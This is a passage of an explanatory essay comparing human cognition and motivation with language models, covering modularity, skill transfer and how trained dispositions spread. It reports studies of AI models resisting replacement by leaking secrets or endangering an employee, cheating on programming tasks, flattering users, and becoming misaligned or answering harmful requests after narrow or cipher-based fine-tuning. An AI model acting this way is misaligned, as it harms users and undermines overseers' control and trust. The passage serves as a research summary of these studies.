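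Comparing options on a common scale of value makes choice domain-general, but the scale doesn't determine what people find rewarding. A forager can compare honey with berries only because something else has already given each a value.

### Is fear a module?

Constructionists, such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, deny that emotions like fear and anger are built-in modules. In Barrett's account, people construct emotions from general ingredients, including pleasant or unpleasant bodily feelings and concepts they learn from their culture. Someone might experience a pounding heart as fear in a dark street and as excitement at a concert. When Kristen Lindquist and colleagues pooled brain-imaging studies in 2012, they found little evidence that any region was devoted to one emotion.

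The case of S.M., a woman with no working amygdala on either side of her brain, shows why this argument does not rule out specialised drives. She handled snakes in a pet shop without fear, though she had often said she hated them. But in 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that she panicked when she breathed air with a high level of carbon dioxide. Constructionists are probably right that "fear" does not name a single mechanism, but S.M.'s reactions suggest that the word may cover more specialised mechanisms, including at least one for suffocation that doesn't need the amygdala.

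### Old drives in new places

Culture gives people motives that no list of ancestral problems would include, such as wanting money, a medal or a proof. Distinguishing a drive's trigger from its behavioural range helps show whether these motives conflict with the idea of narrow drives. The trigger is whatever sets off or satisfies the drive, and the behavioural range is the variety of actions it can lead to. Dust in the nose triggers a sneeze and little else, so sneezing is narrow in both respects. Thirst also has a narrow trigger, but it can lead people to dig a well, read a map or design a desalination plant.

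Learning connects the trigger to new behaviour by making an animal value the means of getting what it wants. In 1936 John Wolfe reported that chimpanzees would work for poker chips if they could exchange them for grapes. Their appetite for fruit now led them to seek plastic discs, which no ancestral chimpanzee had seen. Human planning can add many more steps. A hungry person may study for years to qualify for a job, earn wages and buy food.

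Money can work in this way, and most people lose interest in banknotes that shops no longer accept. But some people keep accumulating money when they already have more than they could spend, which suggests that it can also become rewarding in itself or serve a wish for status. The wish for respect is especially adaptable, because people can admire almost anything. A man may earn respect by answering an insult with his fists in one community and by ignoring it in another, while mathematicians respect people who prove theorems. In each case, the motive responds to other people's regard, and culture determines how to earn it.

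Tooby and colleagues doubt that culture could supply motives without innate drives to build on. If people simply absorbed the values around them, they would not keep wanting things that others punish them for. Yet children refuse food their parents urge on them, and teenagers at religious schools often ignore what the schools teach about sex.

Culture and argument can sometimes change what triggers a motive. Paul Rozin and colleagues found in 1997 that people who avoided meat for moral reasons found it more disgusting than people who avoided it for their health. Some of the moral group may have felt the disgust first and found the moral reasons later. But if moral conviction can produce disgust, evolution did not completely fix what triggers it.

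The evidence therefore does not support a sharp contrast between general reasoning and narrow motives. Reasoning has specialised parts, curiosity is a general drive, and narrow drives can direct behaviour in any field people can think about. Reasoning and motives still differ in how they change when people learn that they are mistaken. A hunter who finds that a trap doesn't work can revise his ideas about traps, because he wants to catch the animal. But learning that a sweetener contains no energy doesn't make it taste less sweet, because people have no comparable drive towards fitness. Hunger, fear, curiosity and the wish for respect still govern much of what people do in farming, medicine and mathematics, even where these drives no longer help them leave more descendants.

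## Do trained networks divide and transfer their skills as humans do?

The human mind combines specialised and general systems, in both its motives and its reasoning. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, could be organised quite differently. They learn mainly by predicting the next word, and their developers do not usually build in separate parts for grammar, arithmetic or social understanding. Researchers can examine them more closely than any brain, because they can record every unit and alter any of them while the network is running.

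### Which neurons do different tasks share?

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains because each seems to rely on a different network in the human brain.

They used a method called attribution patching to look for the important neurons, units that each output a single number called an activation. The method compares two inputs that differ in one detail and need different answers. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". Each neuron gets the score (z₁ − z₂) × g, where z₁ and z₂ are its activations on the two inputs and g measures how much a small change in its activation would affect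 the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron whose activation is 2.5 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", with a g of 0.3, scores 0.6. If nothing later in the network uses that neuron's output, g is 0 and so is the score.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set contains 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 457 neurons when they are in the same domain and about 117 when they are in different domains. Two random sets of 2,000 from a network of two million neurons would share only about two, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

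The scores only estimate how much each neuron matters. To test them, Han and colleagues took the neurons that were important for one task and replaced their activations with those from the alternative input while the model did another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Neurons disrupted | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
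|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning could be due to chance, but the other differences are too large for that. The result for language resembles the cases of S.A. and G.S., who reasoned well despite severe aphasia.

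Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which might explain the overlap. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much weaker model. It got both versions right on 77% of the language problems but on only 3% to 9% of the reasoning problems, where it usually failed because it preferred the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. This shows that the method does not produce the full pattern automatically. It is weaker evidence that the pattern depends on ability, because GPT-2 is also nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six models, and because the method detects what changes a model's answer, so it will find little when the answer stays the same.

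A more direct check grouped the tasks by how similar their wording was. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, the best grouping by wording scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the grouping based on neurons. Wording therefore explains at most part of the pattern. Shared formats may explain some more, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same layout with two solved examples.

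The separation is also a matter of degree. When Han and colleagues counted the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. They examined only neurons, not the attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. A general system could lie in those heads or among the many less important neurons.

The models resemble the human brain less closely than the four domains suggest. Many of the 46 tasks have never been used in a brain scanner. Han and colleagues assign both logic and arithmetic to the multiple-demand network, but Kean and colleagues found that harder logical arguments activated areas outside it. That network is also active during hard tasks of almost every kind, whereas disrupting the models' formal-reasoning neurons barely impaired physical or social reasoning. The models seem to have a specialised system for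 formal problems, and the study does not identify a general-purpose one.

### What single neurons do

Until recently, most researchers thought that neurons in trained networks each did several unrelated jobs. Even if every neuron did, a network could still have separate machinery for each domain. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which could count as one job that grew or as three related jobs.

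In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron with a specialised output can still serve different subjects, such as computing and religion. One of their examples adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

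Models also use many neurons at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each word or piece of a word to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In one family of models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Specialised neurons could therefore form separate modules or belong to widely shared mechanisms, depending on how the network combines them.

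### Does subject matter sway their logic?

The mechanisms a network uses for logic may depend on what it knows about the world. The argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The same reasoning would show that goats are flowers. People often accept such arguments when they believe the conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews experiments in which language models made similar mistakes on such arguments and on Wason's four-card task.

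Models that make these mistakes may still have a general procedure. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who traced the parts of models that handle such arguments. They found mechanisms that work whatever the argument is about, but these were entangled with knowledge of the world, which can bias the result. A person who has learned why the 8 matters in Wason's puzzle may similarly fail to apply the lesson when a conclusion looks right.

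A research competition was still measuring the problem in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a set of 960 arguments, balanced so that valid and invalid ones had believable conclusions equally often. The score was accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + c)), where c is the size of the content effect. A model with no content effect therefore scores its full accuracy, and a c of 5 divides that accuracy by about 2.8. The UFAL-CUNI entry avoided the problem by having a model translate each argument into symbols and a conventional theorem prover judge whether it was valid.

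Most of the experiments behind these claims used models from 2022 to 2025, so the effect may be smaller in current models. Wason's puzzle is also a poor test now, because the answer probably appears many times in models' training data.

### Does training in mathematics help with anything else?

Developers can teach a pre-trained model mathematics in two ways. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

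Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two by training copies of one model on the same mathematics problems. The table gives average scores out of 100. "Other reasoning" covers science, medicine, coding and planning, and the last column covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
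|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both methods seem to have improved other kinds of reasoning, but much of the gain comes from one planning test, where scores rose from 10.7 to more than 65 under either method. Without that test, the average for other reasoning rises from 36.6 to 37.5 after imitation and to 46.2 after reinforcement learning. Imitation made coding worse and severely hurt performance on the tasks in the last column.

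Results like these led researchers to say that reinforcement learning generalises while imitation memorises. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the comparison is usually unequal. In their experiments, reinforcement learning gave the model eight attempts at each problem, while imitation at first gave it one correct solution. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the average general-reasoning score from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation fell short of that. But imitation caught up when the researchers matched the total number of attempts by training on about 138,000 of them, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers. Larger sets contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, which seemed to help with unfamiliar questions.

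Variety and quantity therefore explain much of the difference between the methods, but perhaps not all of it, because imitation worked best when 90% of the attempts came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, add that performance in other subjects can get worse before it improves, so researchers who stop training early may underestimate imitation.

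Some of the apparent transfer may have little to do with reasoning. On one test that Hou and colleagues used, which had multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would achieve. Reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%, but imitating a stronger model's solutions lowered it to 1.1%. Ignorance alone would not put a score so far below chance, so the imitation-trained model probably failed to give its answers in a form that the marking program recognised. Reinforcement learning may have helped partly by correcting the format of answers. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than imitation did, but that gains outside mathematics remained limited.

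Even so, these models show more far transfer than people do after chess lessons or memory training, where careful studies find almost none. This may be because a pre-trained model has already been trained on text about medicine and computer code, so training in mathematics does not have to teach it those subjects. It may only need to instil a habit, such as working in steps and checking them, that helps the model use its earlier training. Huan and colleagues found some sign of this. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how often the model used connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed how often it used many words unrelated to the task. Training in mathematics may help in the same way as the hint in the tumour experiment, which helped people who already had the rest of the solution.

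### A general factor in model scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac in which the figure was 65.6%. Both figures are higher than in people, for whom a single factor accounts for nearly half of the variance.

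This is no better evidence of a single general reasoner in models than it is in humans. A simpler explanation is that models differ enormously in size and amount of training, and more of either improves almost every skill. Suppose ten skills use entirely separate machinery, but each score is the sum of a part that depends on the model's scale, with a variance of 3, and an independent part with a variance of 1. Any two scores then correlate at 3/4, and one factor accounts for about three-quarters of the variance. Among models of the same scale, the correlations would vanish. A sample of people aged from 2 to 20 would produce a large general factor for much the same reason.

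The tests also overlap in what they measure, which inflates the general factor. Some skills are less closely linked than the average suggests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounted for 90% of the variance across 19 models and five tests, but scores for writing code and for hard general knowledge were almost unrelated (r = 0.04). That correlation may rest on only a few models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor, along with smaller links between tests that share a subject.

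### New mathematics as evidence of reach

The best evidence that models can go beyond what they have learned comes from their solutions to previously unsolved problems. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) contrasts the five-page paper with a century of research.

The invariant subspace problem concerns linear rules that turn one list of numbers into another. A set of lists is invariant if the rule never takes a member out of the set. For lists of a fixed length of at least two, with complex numbers allowed, every such rule has an eigenvector, a list that it only multiplies by a constant, and the multiples of that list form an invariant set. For infinite lists, the rule that turns (x₁, x₂, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …) has no eigenvector, but the lists that begin with 0 still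 form an invariant set. The problem is whether every bounded linear rule on a Hilbert space, such as the space of infinite lists whose squares have a finite sum, leaves some closed subspace invariant other than zero and the whole space. Claude constructed a rule that leaves no such subspace invariant. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal version of the proof, confirmed that it addresses the right kind of space, and ran it successfully through three independent proof checkers.

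Two weeks earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude and that it runs to more than 250,000 pages.

No model could have copied these proofs from its training data, so both are strong evidence that models do more than repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence that models' abilities carry over as far as people's do. People do topology with brains that evolved for tasks like tracking antelope, without any selection for proving theorems. Developers train models on vast amounts of mathematics, so Claude was moving from solved problems to unsolved ones within a subject it had studied.

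Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, since a program can check an answer or a formal proof. In much paid freelance work, such as making an animation or a floor plan, the client may care about many things that no program can judge, so a model's success with theorems is a poor guide to how well it would do the job.

### Separate parts and broad competence

The six models that Han and colleagues studied averaged between 81% and 85% in each of the four domains, although the neurons most important for each domain were largely distinct. This specialisation evidently did not limit the models to one kind of problem.

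Han and colleagues suggest that needing a broad range of skills may even lead a model to specialise internally. Predicting the last pages of a detective novel can require a model to eliminate suspects, work out motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. Using separate neurons for these calculations would keep them from interfering with each other and let the model learn about one without damaging what it knows about the others. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Han and colleagues cite work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who built brain-like specialisation into models and found that they reasoned as well as before. That result suggests that a model can specialise without losing ability, but it does not show that needing a broad range of skills produces specialisation.

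Yudkowsky's forecast assumes that a simple core structure explains general intelligence. The evidence from trained networks does not rule out such a core, which could lie in the mechanisms that different domains share. But a network can be broadly competent while using largely separate systems for different kinds of reasoning, so breadth alone is not evidence that training has produced such a core.

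## How widely do trained dispositions spread in AI models?

A developer who trains a model to admit uncertainty about medical questions may hope that it will also admit uncertainty about law and engineering. The training might instead have no effect outside medicine, or it might make the model refuse to give advice about anything. Whether a trained disposition spreads at all is a different question from whether it spreads as the developer intended. For example, a system that pursued the wrong goal in every situation would have a disposition that had spread very widely, but not as intended. Soares's forecast that abilities will extend further than dispositions is mainly about intended spread.

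### Broad harm from narrow examples

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful advice in conversations unrelated to code, which nobody had intended. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley's group presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that models learn in pre-training to imitate many kinds of author. Flawed code with no innocent purpose suggests a malicious author, so fine-tuning on it may lead the model to write like such a person on every subject.

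The same paper tests a version of this idea. Before any fine-tuning, the model's activations contained a component that four unrelated domains shared. Removing this component throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Narrow training therefore seems to strengthen a disposition already available from pre-training, much as training in mathematics may help a model use skills it already has.

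*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment, but the results depended heavily on minor details of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct a model almost immediately, but most of this improvement came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

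Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers on those subjects and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. The two rates approximately followed Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in), where p_in is the rate on the trained subject, p_out is the rate on another subject, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it.

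Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions will give them to about 31% of questions about home repairs, and a model that gives them to 98% of medical questions will give them to about 77% of repair questions. If β were 0.4, the first model's rate for repair questions would still be 31%, but the second's would be only 63%.

Training for longer or at a different speed mostly moved models along the same line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening what they learned. Changing only the last three layers of the network produced a flatter line than changing only the first three. For spread from medicine to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. The line was less accurate for models that the researchers had left out when fitting it, especially in predicting unsafe answers.

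Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Generalization* that adding examples of aligned behaviour to the training data did not prevent misalignment from spreading. Penalising the model for changing its responses to such examples worked better.

### Side effects of harmless traits

Training on apparently harmless traits has side effects too. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) tried to strengthen 24 traits one at a time in three models, then measured how the other traits changed. The traits included cooperation, narcissism and concern for animals. The study used four methods: instructing the model to show the trait, giving it eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning it on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning.

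Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for each trait. Hunter and colleagues converted a score s to ln(q/(1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5)/101, so that a change from 95 to 99 counts for more than a change from 50 to 54. They then divided by a standard deviation to make the traits comparable. In 237 successful runs, the average side effect was typically 0.27 times the size of the intended effect.

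For example, suppose every answer scores 50 for both cooperation and risk-taking before training, and the two traits have the same standard deviation. Training then raises the cooperation score to 95, which is a rise from 0 to about 2.85 on the converted scale. A side effect of typical size would be 0.27 × 2.85 = 0.77, which would move the risk-taking score from 50 to about 69 or about 31, depending on its direction.

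Some side effects were much larger than average. Fine-tuning models to cooperate raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Training one trait often changed another without the reverse happening. A developer therefore could not reliably identify the harmless traits that encourage a bad one by training a model to have the bad trait and seeing what else changed.

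Some of the spread was unrelated to the chosen trait. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data designed to teach no particular trait, and the models' traits still shifted. One model tended to drift back towards how it behaved before its developers trained it as an assistant, refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less care for users. Any fine-tuning may partly undo earlier training, which would look like the spread of a new disposition.

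Predictions based on which traits go together in people correlated only modestly, at 0.32, with the side effects of fine-tuning. For example, cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but fine-tuning models to cooperate made them less agreeable. These results come from one run for each combination of trait, method and model. The training examples may also have taught more than one trait at once, since an answer that shows cooperation usually shows other things too.

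### What a list of values leaves out

AI companies write long documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that describe the values they want their models to have. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) drew 66 values from that constitution. They trained separate copies of four models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, then gave every copy scenarios in which two values conflicted.

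If a model's rate of acting on some other value rises from a to a′, the effect is (a′ − a)/(1 − a), the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If the rate falls, the effect is (a′ − a)/a. A rise from 60% to 70% counts as 0.25, and a fall from 60% to 45% counts as −0.25.

The similarity between written descriptions of two values had almost no correlation (0.05) with how training on one affected the other. The similarity between examples of behaviour that expressed the values was a better guide. The best methods compared the model's internal activations as it processed such examples, and reached a correlation of 0.45. No measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because training on honesty may affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty.

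This matters when developers combine values. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated the values into each conversation to see whether the model would return to them. The model did so more reliably when its values had similar activations (a correlation of 0.43), but similarity between the values' descriptions made no clear difference. People who judge a set of values by reading it may therefore miss conflicts that emerge in training.

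### Getting dispositions to spread as intended

One remedy is to teach the model why its developers want it to behave in certain ways. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage called midtraining between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which models learned from synthetic documents discussing the principles they were supposed to follow.

In one demonstration, two copies of a model were trained on different documents and then given identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and that copy later preferred cheaper art and transport. The other copy's documents explained them by a liking for American things, and that copy later took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese examples fitted both values, and the earlier documents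 determined which one spread.

Li, Wichers and colleagues then tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent learned that it might be replaced and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone came close to these results. But with enough fine-tuning on examples that included reasoning, one of the models did about as well without midtraining, so midtraining may help less in models that receive very extensive training.

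OpenAI has reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with difficult conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, this one did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

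Some of those evaluations covered subjects that were also in the training data. In a stricter test, the extra conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations that were not about health. For instance, it became less likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks. When the researchers kept the multi-subject conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, so the improvement seems to have depended on rewarding good behaviour.

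Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.07 |
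| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad health advice, but the harm spread much less in the second. The comparison does not show that the beneficial traits limited the spread, because the first model had received no reinforcement learning at all.

A different OpenAI experiment, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), found much less spread. One copy of a model learned from 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing good actions, a second from the same number about AI systems choosing bad ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the first two behaved about equally well on most tests, and when the copies worked as agents,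 the three did not differ significantly on average.

This conflicts less with the Anthropic result than it seems to. The OpenAI documents were mostly about fictional AI systems, whereas the Anthropic ones explained the principles the model itself was meant to follow. OpenAI also deliberately left out safety training after midtraining, while the Anthropic method depended on later fine-tuning. Midtraining may have little lasting effect on its own but strongly influence what a model learns from later examples.

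Ambiguous examples can also lead models to the wrong conclusion. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed models choices in which a moral value always went with a superficial feature. For example, a user might always prefer formal assistants that avoid harm to informal ones that promote justice. The model then had to predict whether the same user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and all scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Telling them to follow the underlying value helped somewhat, but they still scored below 50%.

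The examples fitted both interpretations equally well, so following the formal style was not strictly an error. The models also inferred a user's preferences from examples in a prompt, with no change to their parameters. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how trained dispositions spread. But it suggests that developers should not expect models to pick out the intended value when the examples also fit something simpler.

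### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that the asymmetry likely runs in the opposite direction to the one Soares and Yudkowsky describe. The central claim is that judging outcomes is easier than producing them. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and recognising that a city is pleasant is easier than building it. Young children, similarly, know what they want long before they are good at getting it.

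Millidge finds the same pattern in AI. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores their answers according to human preferences. The reward model can be a small addition to a much larger network, which suggests that judging takes less machinery than acting. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people write about values so often. And a system that only judges outcomes can handle uncertainty cautiously by rating unfamiliar ones as bad, whereas a system that has to act in an unfamiliar situation has no equally easy option.

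These are good reasons to expect AI systems to understand what people want. The usual reply is that a system can know what people want without wanting it too. On this view, Millidge has shown that one capability, moral judgement, will carry over to many situations. Emergent misalignment provides some evidence for the reply. Hunter and colleagues cite research by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, who found that models with emergent misalignment were aware of their own misalignment, so being able to recognise bad behaviour had not prevented it.

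Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals also supports the reply. A model disposed to flatter people could remain so even while understanding that its developers disapprove.

But developers can use good judgement to shape behaviour by rewarding a model for acting as a reliable judge recommends. The results of Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that such training can improve behaviour well beyond the subjects it covers. The disagreement is therefore about how firmly training can connect a model's actions to its judgement. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in a system that acts partly from habit and partly from planning, and warns that a model trained hard against a weaker judge may find ways to fool it.

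### Comparing skills with dispositions

The most direct comparison so far supports Soares. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) taught models to work with text in which a fixed rule replaced each letter with another. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini did almost as well on tests of knowledge and reasoning in this code as in plain English. Its scores fell by about 10 percentage points on one test and rose by 1 and 5 points on two others. But its rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from 13.3% to 74.3%.

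The comparison is unequal because the fine-tuning data included some harmful examples in the code as well as ordinary tasks. Li, Sovrano and colleagues report that the gap can appear without the harmful examples. They also found it in models that learned the code only from examples in a prompt. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of harmful responses rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from zero to 12.0%.

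Even so, the 10-point fall in examination scores and the 61-point rise in the harmful rate do not show that the models' skills held up six times as well as their caution. Li, Sovrano and colleagues say that the two measures do not share a numerical scale. The scores might have fallen further on harder questions, and the harmful rate might have risen less if the requests had been more blatantly dangerous.

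Statistical summaries have the same problem. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 28.2% of the variance in alignment scores among OpenAI models, compared with 75% for ability scores in the study of 156 models. The wide range of model sizes in the larger sample probably inflated the 75%, so the difference might not mean that good behaviour is less unified than ability.

For a fair comparison, researchers could train one copy of a model to answer medical questions more accurately and an identical copy to answer them more cautiously, until both had improved equally on the scale that Mukherjee and colleagues used. They would then test both copies on the same questions about law, cooking and engineering. If accuracy rose by 1 unit in medicine and 0.5 in law, while caution rose by 1 and 0.3, the skill would have spread further than the disposition. A third copy, trained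 on neutral material, would show how much of each change would have happened with any fine-tuning.

Researchers have most of the tools for this. Mukherjee and colleagues borrowed their method from research on accuracy, so it already works for at least some skills. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, compares each harmful set of training data with a matched harmless one, and also reports capability.

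It would be harder to measure whether a disposition had spread as intended than whether an ability had. More accurate answers are better in every subject, but a cautious model can become too cautious. A simple count of cautious answers might treat a warning about a risky contract and a refusal to discuss contracts as equal successes, although a lawyer's client needs the warning. Researchers would have to define good behaviour in each new subject before training.

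Dispositions may also differ in how widely they spread. Mukherjee and colleagues found that when they trained models to flatter users about legal questions, the models flattered them almost as often about medicine, finance and sport. Unsafe advice usually spread less completely. Comparing mathematics with flattery could therefore give a different result from comparing mathematics with recklessness.

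## Where does the comparison between human minds and trained networks fail?

Evolution, learning within a lifetime and culture all shaped people, and AI researchers disagree about which of them resembles the training of a network. Even so, the human case will keep influencing forecasts about AI until researchers fairly compare how skills and dispositions spread in networks.

### Two mappings

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes compares training to the learning one brain does in a lifetime, and the code that developers write to the genome. For a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the code that sets up the learning and rewards is like a genome, and training is like growing up. In a table, Byrnes also spells out some of what Yudkowsky and Soares leave implicit.

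| In humans | Training as evolution (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Training as lifetime learning (Byrnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' design work, perhaps with an automated search for good settings |
| Genome | The network's parameters | Code for learning and reward |
| Learning within a life | The trained system's own reasoning | Training |
| Culture | The trained system's later discoveries | What systems discover while running without close supervision |

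In the first mapping, people are a trained system that did not adopt the standard that shaped it, since they are indifferent to genetic fitness. In the second, the training signal is the reward that innate drives provide, and people do pursue much of what those drives reward, such as food, company and respect. The main failure is then that the rewards only roughly matched fitness. Developers can also choose rewards that only roughly match what they want, but they can change those rewards.

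In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist briefly defends the first mapping. The pessimist brings up evolution because it is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence, and thinks that its differences from gradient descent don't affect the lesson. This defence is weaker now that language models are competent in so many fields, because they are a second example and researchers can experiment on them directly.

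### Why human abilities jumped

Pope objects that human abilities grew rapidly for a reason that does not apply to AI. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Cumulative culture let people pass what they learned on to later generations.

By his rough calculation, if a brain makes two small changes a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the population's genes once. Even if culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. A change in a brain is not really comparable to a change in a gene pool, but even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

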